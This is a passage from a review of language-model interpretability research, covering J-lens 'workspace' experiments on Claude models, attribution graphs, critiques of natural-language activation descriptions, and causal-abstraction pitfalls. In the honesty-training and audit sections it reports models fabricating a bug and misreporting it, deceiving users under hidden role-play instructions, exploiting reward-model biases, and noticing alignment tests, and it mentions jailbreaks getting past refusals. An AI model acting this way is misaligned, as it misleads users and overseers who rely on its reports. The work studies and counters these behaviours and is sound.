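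Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the invited responses, gives the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although the next word is unlikely to be "basketball". Nanda thinks the J-lens did better than the logit lens in the team's tests mostly because it includes later positions. The J-lens still doesn't perfectly separate what a model could say from what it is about to say. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the average depends heavily on effects at or near an activation's own position and on effects involving a few particular positions, and proposes ways to separate the two.

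Building a J-lens takes little text or compute. Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens built from only ten passages beat the other lenses. Nanda's team built one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from four passages, in about an hour on eight H200 chips. That is a small fraction of the compute needed for the NLA for the much smaller Gemma model.

### What the J-space is

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, the corresponding row of WJₗ. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so combining enough of these directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding up at most k token directions, each in a positive amount. If k were 1, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin, one per token, and the sum of two points on different rays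 would usually lie outside it. So the J-space isn't a space in the usual mathematical sense, as a reader warned in the LessWrong forum discussion *a global workspace in language models*.

Any activation then splits into a J-space part (the nearest point in the set) and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance in activations. The split depends on k, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of k is somewhat arbitrary. They usually keep it at 25 or below, because beyond about 25 word directions, adding another improves the fit no more than adding a random direction. Individual experiments use 10, 16 or 25.

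The J-space behaves like a workspace only between about 38% and 92% of the way from the model's first layer to its last. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and readings from later layers show the next word. The noise may mean that the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that the average Jacobian is a poor guide so far from the output.

### Reporting a thought and holding one in mind

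The team looked for five properties, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first is report. When the researchers told the model to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" stood high in the J-lens reading just before the answer, and the model wrote "Soccer". They then repeated the run with a swap. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for soccer and rugby. The amounts of each in an activation h are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Exchanging the two amounts gives c′, and the intervention is

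h → h + V(c′ − c)

This leaves the rest of the activation as it was. The model now answered "Rugby".

To test whether any representation of rugby would have had this effect, the researchers made one without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of this representation accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance. When they scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. That 5% fell to zero when they held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values.

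Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens partly selects for a link with report. The other four properties are a stronger test because the formula for Jₗ includes none of them.

To test directed control, the researchers had the model copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the readings moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers, then switched to the rest of the word. In 95% of such trials, the answer was among the top five words in the readings at some point in the copied sentence. This fell to 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a subject such as citrus fruits.

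Some of this is priming, since just mentioning a subject put it in the J-space almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it. But calling the subject irrelevant made it appear much less often, so the model has some control. Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-space readings, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved. The instruction therefore changed the J-space but left the model's representation of the code itself largely unchanged. Real examples, by contrast, moved the probes by three to six standard deviations across four tests of this kind.

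### Reasoning through unspoken steps

The experiment on the third property, internal reasoning, resembles the one on Dallas and Texas. The prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the readings of the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, a swap to a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

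The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case swapping it would only change the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also tried swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has computed the answer. The researchers also built directions for the unspoken steps without the lens and, as before, split them into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space amounts fixed.

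The test of flexible use, the fourth property, applied the same swap to many questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, including 42 of the 48 country swaps and none of the number swaps. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there with directions that don't match the number words. The second explanation would be consistent with the theory, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer it.

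### What still works without the J-space

The fifth property, selectivity, means that only some tasks depend on the J-space. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, then swapped Spanish for French at the tokens of the question that followed.

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
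| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in every task, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the model is using it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the model has two routes for the same fact and that the swap disrupts only the route used for reporting and flexible reasoning.

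In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, to disrupt its reasoning and not just its output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with one unspoken step fell to nearly zero. The model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text. It did much worse at translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets, where it scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

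Removing the J-space hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered directly. The researchers infer that the written steps do some of what the J-space would otherwise do. If they are right, a model that needs to write less keeps more of its reasoning in the J-space, where the lens can at least partly recover it.

The researchers call the tasks that survive "automatic" and the ones that fail "flexible". But they suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" for a language model, and they can't say in advance which tasks will need the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space can't be wrong. The experiments with a single fact, such as the language of a passage, avoid this problem because the information stays the same and only the task changes.

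### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons with representations of what it could say, then training it to say something different when asked should change how it behaves when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They collected ten thousand partly finished tasks and cut each off at a random turn.
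2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write an answer with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the answer from the task and the question alone.

Training never rewarded better conduct in the tasks themselves, and the tests never included a reflection question. In the first test, the model had to summarise progress after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 meant admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting the bug as real. The second test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

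After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent in the J-space before the model wrote anything. The researchers then removed the directions for these words from both the original and the trained model.

| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
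| Role-plays | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the words reversed nearly all of the improvement. The role-play results are less clear because removal also made the original model worse. With the words removed from both models, the trained model scored 0.25 lower than the original, compared with 0.33 lower before removal, so about three-quarters of its advantage remained. The researchers suggest that the remaining advantage depends on J-space words missing from their list or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

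Nanda likes the technique but doesn't count it as much evidence for the theory, because other ideas about how language models work could have led someone to try it. This is a fair point about the improved behaviour, which a general lesson about honesty would also explain. The removal experiment on the planted bug is more specific evidence, as it shows that the improvement depends on directions the lens had picked out.

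### How much of a workspace it is

The name "global workspace" implies more than a set of useful directions. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effect it has. The strongest is that the stream also has the other features described by global workspace theory, including specialised modules that all receive its contents. Butlin and colleagues find strong support for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second.

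The J-lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so their wide influence isn't surprising. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also finds that, on open models, the lens favours directions whose content grows through the layers, persists from token to token and acts similarly across contexts. These properties would be expected of a shared workspace, but a lens that selects for them would find them in unrelated representations too.

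The most direct evidence for a shared mechanism comes from an experiment on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that copy word directions most strongly and accurately. They then added a word direction to the model's activations on a prompt and asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model named the word in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they switched off those heads. Switching off random heads from the same layers did not lower that rate. Butlin's group replies that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only fragments of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

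Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark, but they objected in their first draft that it didn't show ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the brain's workspace. The Anthropic team then ran a new experiment, blending the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation followed the blend smoothly. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it also supports the view that something in the model really changes at that depth. But the switch occurs across the whole activation and is only somewhat quicker and sharper in the J-space part.

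They also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot, since human working memory holds three or four items. New tests with word lists showed that many of the 25 are related to each other. After the model read a few animal names, the readings filled with other animals, including ones it hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two at any single layer.

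Recurrence remains a difference. In the brain, loops of activity sustain the workspace's contents and send them back to the processors that produced them, but a standard language model has no such loops. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can act as a loop for as many steps as there are layers, and that a model can add more steps by writing words and reading them back. Writing and rereading carries far less information than the brain's loops, because each step must pass through a single token.

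Models that reuse their layers do have loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated eleven kinds of intervention from the original study on three of these models. Each model passed a different set of tests, and the differences followed how the models had been trained, not their size. When the researchers changed an activation in only one loop, later loops recomputed the content from the text and partly restored the original answer. So recurrence, which the brain theory treats as central, can make a single change to the workspace less effective.

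### Replication, and concepts longer than a word

Nanda and two students tested the central results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from 25 passages. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported, and telling the model to think of something had a moderate effect on the lens readings. The lens also recovered unwritten steps in questions that crossed languages. The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may be because his team made mistakes or because the model was weaker.

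On questions with one unspoken step, swapping the step had some effect on Qwen, but swapping the answer always worked better. In Claude, the main reason to think that swapping the step didn't just change the answer was that the step took effect earlier. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. He still accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and thinks the J-space roughly approximates it.

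The J-lens can show only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to connect. Its list of words also doesn't show how they relate, such as which of two people is threatening the other. Some readings make no sense, for reasons Gurnee and colleagues don't yet understand. The vocabulary also affects what a researcher can find. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team saw one meaning "what does it mean" appear at ambiguous sentences. When they subtracted that token's direction and three similar ones, the model was less likely to notice puns. It responded to "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the nutritional value of eggs.

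Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. The template lens averages the activations at points where a chosen word would come next, so it can find "blackmail", but only if someone has listed the word in advance. The oracle lens trains a model to suggest phrases whose directions add up to the activation. It resembles an NLA, except that its reconstructor stays fixed while the other model learns, which should make invented claims less likely. It captures 31% of the variance, which is less than an NLA captures, though the two measures differ somewhat.

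A third approach, the Concept Lens, needs much less preparation. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use words from the J-lens as possible beginnings of phrases. Given "black" and the original text, the model generates completions such as "black hole". The method then derives a direction for each phrase and compares it with the activation. Across five open models, the correct concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of 2,400 prompts, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for at least 80% of prompts on every model. Most failures therefore happen because the model never generates the right phrase. The phrases it generates also depend on the text as well as on the activation.

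## The case that only intervention shows what an internal state does

Researchers supported both NLA descriptions and J-lens readings by changing an activation and observing the output. On one view, an explanation of a model's internal state is credible only if it correctly predicts how changing that state will change the output. A probe, a label or a fluent description can suggest what a state does but can't confirm it, because it could look the same even if the state had no effect on the output.

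### Tracing the path from Dallas to Austin

The usual example is the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" by first identifying Texas or had memorised a similar sentence. To find out, they needed to divide the computation into parts that a person could recognise. The model's neurons are poor candidates because a single neuron can represent several concepts.

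They therefore worked with a substitute model. Besides attention heads, the layers of a language model contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at one position in the text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. At each layer l, the transcoder reads the activation xₗ and computes a list of feature amounts aₗ. It then predicts the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

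aₗ = f(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗa₁ + D₂,ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗaₗ

E and D are learned matrices, and f sets small values to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real MLP output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

The substitute is too inaccurate to stand in for the model on its own. On a smaller, 18-layer model, the best transcoder chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions. So for each prompt they study, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add an error term at each layer to correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The substitute's output on that prompt then matches the original's exactly.

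These corrections also make the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. If feature s has amount aₛ and its connection to feature t has strength w, its direct effect on t is aₛw. An attribution graph is a diagram with features as points and these effects as arrows. The arrows that enter a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature might receive 3 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −0.5 from an error term, for a total of 3.5. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential points. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

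In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also evidence of a shortcut alongside these two steps. Because the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on Haiku itself:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model answered with other state capitals.
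- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for naming a capital but hardly affected "Texas".
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.
- Suppressing "Texas" and activating "California" made the model answer "Sacramento". The researchers had found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

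They chose the labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so the model's answers could have contradicted the graph. A probe, by contrast, would have detected Texas even if Haiku had not used it to retrieve "Austin".

Most attempts do not give such clear results. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several other groups have re-implemented the method, and a public software library for applying it supports small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

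### What a reconstruction score leaves unchecked

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that an NLA's reconstruction score can't replace these experiments. A description can score well if it distinguishes the state from others the model could be in, even if it is wrong about what the state does. In their terms, the score tests whether a description is sufficient to recover the activation, not whether it is faithful.

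A description of an internal state might say that the state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of those words is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the claim about bad news does not lower the description's score, which measures how well the activation can be rebuilt from it. Replacing that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words change the rebuilt activation. An intervention could separate the two claims, because they predict different behaviour when someone alters the state.

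Their other example also uses Texas, which can be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only Texas from either phrase, so both get the same score. They argue that the first phrase shows how the model arrived at Texas, while the second only names the state. They concede that a real activation contains much more than Texas, so a real reconstructor would not treat the phrases identically.

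The example is also less clear than they suggest. Swapping Texas for California would produce "Sacramento" whichever phrase a reader preferred, so the swap can't decide between the phrases. An intervention tests only the part of an explanation that predicts its result. Suppressing "Dallas" does bear on the difference, because it weakened "Texas" and so showed that the model had got to "Texas" from Dallas.

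The general argument still holds despite this problem. A state's effect depends on the target model's later layers, but the reconstruction score compares activations at only one layer. An accurate description of that effect may still help the reconstructor if its wording happens to be associated with the right kind of activation, but a high score doesn't require an accurate description.

The developers' own test fits the argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness to the right topic would produce this result whether or not the claims were true. All the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, so the test provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning. The rate of false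 claims about the text also stayed roughly flat during training, although a score that favoured true claims should have lowered it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on the score alone either. They used other methods to check the descriptions in their case studies, but how much those checks establish is still in dispute.

### Editing "reward" to "penalty"

The hardest case for Šekrst and Geld is the experiment in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description led Claude Opus 4.6 to give odd numbers more often. A formula in the model's instructions gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. Without the formula, Opus always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. Opus never mentioned the reward for even numbers, but the NLA's descriptions did. They also mentioned a suspicion that the prompt was an alignment test.

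The researchers changed the model's activation at the bracket that closes the formula's tag, where the model strongly represented the reward. They edited five descriptions of that activation, averaged the resulting directions and added the average at the bracket. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model always answered with a number, so the change hadn't simply disrupted the model.

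Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's latent belief about the situation, which came before its choice of number. They reason that the edited word, unlike "mouse" in the rhyme experiment, played no part in the answer.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice but not that it was a belief. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. They think the original state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, since the edit would affect each of these in the same way.

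The position of the edit gives some evidence about what the original state represented. An activation depends only on the text up to its own position, and the bracket comes before the user's request, so the original state there can't have been a decision about how to answer that request. It is more likely to be information about the reward. But the model also finishes reading the formula at the bracket, so we would expect to find a representation of the instructions there.

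The comparison with a random direction is also weak, because it shows only that an arbitrary direction has less effect. A fairer comparison would use a direction from a different edit to the same descriptions that didn't change the reward. To support the word "belief", the researchers could test whether the same direction changes other behaviour that should depend on the reward, such as the model's answer when asked which numbers earn it.

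Šekrst and Geld propose to use this kind of experiment routinely. An investigator would edit a claim about what a state does and pass both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation hardly changed, the score gave the claim no support, and the investigator would mark it as unverified. If it did change, the investigator would add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and compare the resulting behaviour with the claim. This takes much less work than tracing a graph for every prompt. The claim must still imply something specific, though, and claims about hidden aims are often compatible with many kinds of behaviour.

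### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a general way to match claims to evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which rises from observation to intervention to counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Evidence at one level doesn't by itself justify a claim at a higher level. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, which prompts called jailbreaks get past.

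| Evidence | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations accompany refusal? | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | Whether this layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
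| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, which change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

By this standard, a good probe, a well-labelled feature and a reconstruction score all provide observational evidence. Replacing the Texas features with California ones is an intervention, and it shows that changing those features is enough to change the answer. It doesn't show that the Texas features are necessary for "Austin", because another route might produce the same word without them. The shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found may be such a route.

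The same caution applies to steering. If adding a direction makes a model more polite, and adding more of it strengthens the effect, researchers have found a way to control politeness. Joshi and colleagues argue that this doesn't yet show that the model has an internal variable for politeness. The direction might mix several concepts or exploit a path that the model doesn't normally use. The stronger claim would need further evidence, for example that the direction works on very different texts and doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

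Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactuals as largely unverifiable without controlled data, but they are easier to test in a neural network than in a patient who has taken a drug. Researchers can rerun the same prompt, changing one activation and keeping everything else the same, which directly answers the question about that activation. But a question about a concept, such as "What if the model had not expected a reward?", has no definite answer until someone specifies which numbers to change and which to hold fixed.

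In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. They sorted the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure may reflect loose wording more than bad experiments.

Neel Nanda and others have defended the more pragmatic approach of judging a method by how well it performs on tasks chosen to resemble the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. They cite probes that stop working on new kinds of text and edits to a model's knowledge whose effects disappear when someone rephrases the question. The pragmatic standard seems good enough for deciding where to look next, but it is riskier for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

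### When the substitute takes different steps

Interventions have weaknesses too, and attribution graphs share some of them because they rely on a substitute model. Error terms make the substitute's output match the original model's on the prompt under study, but Ameisen and colleagues stress that the two models may still use different mechanisms. They test for this by disturbing both models and comparing the results, which broadly agree, with some deviations.

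A cross-layer transcoder can hide intermediate steps in a model's computation. Its features can write to every later layer, and training usually penalises an extra connection from an active feature less than it penalises activating another feature. An early feature for "Dallas" could therefore write "Austin" straight into a late layer, and the graph would show one step where the model had taken two. The graph also shows which information moved between positions but not why, because the attention patterns are copied from the model.

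Some of the agreement between the graph and the intervention experiments is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer are bound to match the direct effects in the graph. For this reason, the researchers give most weight to the model's actual output. Haiku's own later layers produced the answer "Sacramento", and a badly inaccurate substitute model would have been unlikely to predict it.

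### Several circuits for one behaviour

Competing explanations of a network can pass all the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

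Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for groups of neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

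The second result is more troubling for the intervention standard because these matches had passed an intervention test. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so each neuron needs to separate only a few cases and many labels fit it equally well. A small network may also contain several parts that can do the same job. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700.

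One reply is that a researcher who only wants to predict and control a network can accept any explanation that allows this, just as physicists accept equivalent formulations of mechanics that posit different quantities and give the same predictions. This reply is less satisfying when the researcher wants to know whether a model reached an answer by reasoning or by a shortcut, because the rival explanations disagree about that.

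Stricter tests could also reduce the number of candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, or to show that the parts it leaves out make no difference. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some reason to hope that a language model has fewer competing explanations because it learns so many tasks. But larger networks had more explanations, and nobody has shown which effect is stronger in a model the size of Claude.

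### Mappings that can match anything

An algorithm matches a network if it is a causal abstraction of the network, which means their internal states can be mapped to each other so that an intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. By this definition, "find the state, then find its capital" describes Haiku's computation if changing the activation that maps to "state" always has the effect that changing the state would have in the algorithm.

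Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this definition is too easy to satisfy when the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. One of their tasks is to complete a text that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name.

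To test it, the researchers run the network on this text and on another in which the person named first is the giver. A reversible function φ converts each activation into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They copy those numbers from the second list into the first and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁), with the variable's entries taken from φ(h₂))

The algorithm now predicts "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The researchers train φ to maximise this share, then measure it on new examples.

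When φ was a flexible neural network, accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable φ exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that activations lose no information about the input, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated φ can then compute the algorithm's answer from the activation and produce a new activation that makes the network give that answer, so φ performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

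Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since it needs perfect information about the network and its states. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data. Their experiments are more worrying because the mappings in them did work on new examples.

The common remedy is to allow only linear mappings. With these, the match came close to perfect only in a fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the restriction is plausible because later parts of the system can probably easily use any information that a linear mapping can extract. It also reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks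 do. Sutter and colleagues read the evidence differently and think some concepts in neural networks are non-linear, in which case the restriction would hide them.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear mappings can mislead. Some link features that have no causal connection in the model and so imitate the variable a researcher was looking for. In one test, a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations were less prone to this, but they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible mapping.

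The Dallas experiment is less exposed to these problems, because nobody trained its features to turn "Austin" into "Sacramento". The transcoder learned to imitate Haiku's MLPs, and the researchers chose the California features from a different prompt. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" is less exposed for the same reason. An NLA's reconstructor is a large and very flexible mapping, but it was trained only to rebuild activations from descriptions, not to change what the model did next.

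## Whether the translations report the model or guess from its text

A verbaliser is also a language model, so it can write a convincing description without reporting anything the target model has worked out. It can infer from an activation what text the target was reading, then describe that text and add its own knowledge of the world. If the description of an activation at the word "Dallas" mentions Texas, the target may have retrieved Texas, or the verbaliser may have recognised Dallas and retrieved Texas itself.

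*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines information about a model as privileged if people can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model and reading its answers. Input inversion, which recovers the input text from activations, yields nothing privileged, because anyone studying the model already has the text.

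### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues repeated a test that earlier researchers had used to support Patchscopes and the LatentQA verbaliser. The target reads a text about a subject such as the United States, and the verbaliser must use the target's activations to name a related fact, such as the country's currency. For comparison, they gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

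| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA verbaliser | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the text alone did as well as or better than either method. But on Llama, the LatentQA verbaliser was significantly better than the text alone at naming an athlete's sport and position, and significantly worse at naming the country a food comes from.

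The verbalisers must have used the activations to some extent, since they had no other information about which country the question meant. But the test can't show whether the target or the verbaliser retrieved the dollar. To see how far input inversion could explain the scores, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input text from activations at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. When the text was rebuilt from activations at every position, Llama again averaged 0.64. Text rebuilt from a single activation, which is all that Patchscopes or an NLA receives, was less accurate, and the answers matched Patchscopes on only about half of the kinds of fact.

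### Facts that only one of the models knows

A fairer test uses facts that the target has learned and the verbaliser hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with the people's names, the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%, and the answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, both methods scored zero on everything, although the target had learned the facts.

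They also tried the reverse, giving the verbalisers facts about imaginary people that the target had never encountered. A faithful translation should have scored zero, but the verbalisers gave the "right" answer 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the attribute.

The reverse test is the stronger evidence. In a later version of the experiment, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, even a probe trained on the target's activations scored only 18% to 38%. Those activations may have contained little information about the facts for the verbaliser to translate. All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and none used an NLA.

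An NLA's verbaliser begins as a copy of the target, so the two contain mostly the same information, which makes it harder to tell which of them a description draws on. This problem affects one of Anthropic's audits, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the biases, and sometimes named the fictional Oxford study that had introduced them, although the text used to train the NLA never did. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it also contained information about the study.

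Verbalisers that answer questions can also guess from the question itself. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes splitting the work between two models. The first writes a text from the activation without seeing any question, and the second answers from that text alone. A reader can then check whether the answer was in the text, which helps catch invented answers. It doesn't help with inversion, where the text recovers the input instead of reporting the model's reasoning, because the first model learns to reconstruct the input.

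### Competition mathematics in a single pass

When a model answers a mathematics problem immediately, its working doesn't appear in the text. Researchers used this to test the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 school competition problems. They told each model to give only the answer and had the NLA describe the activation at the last position before the answer.

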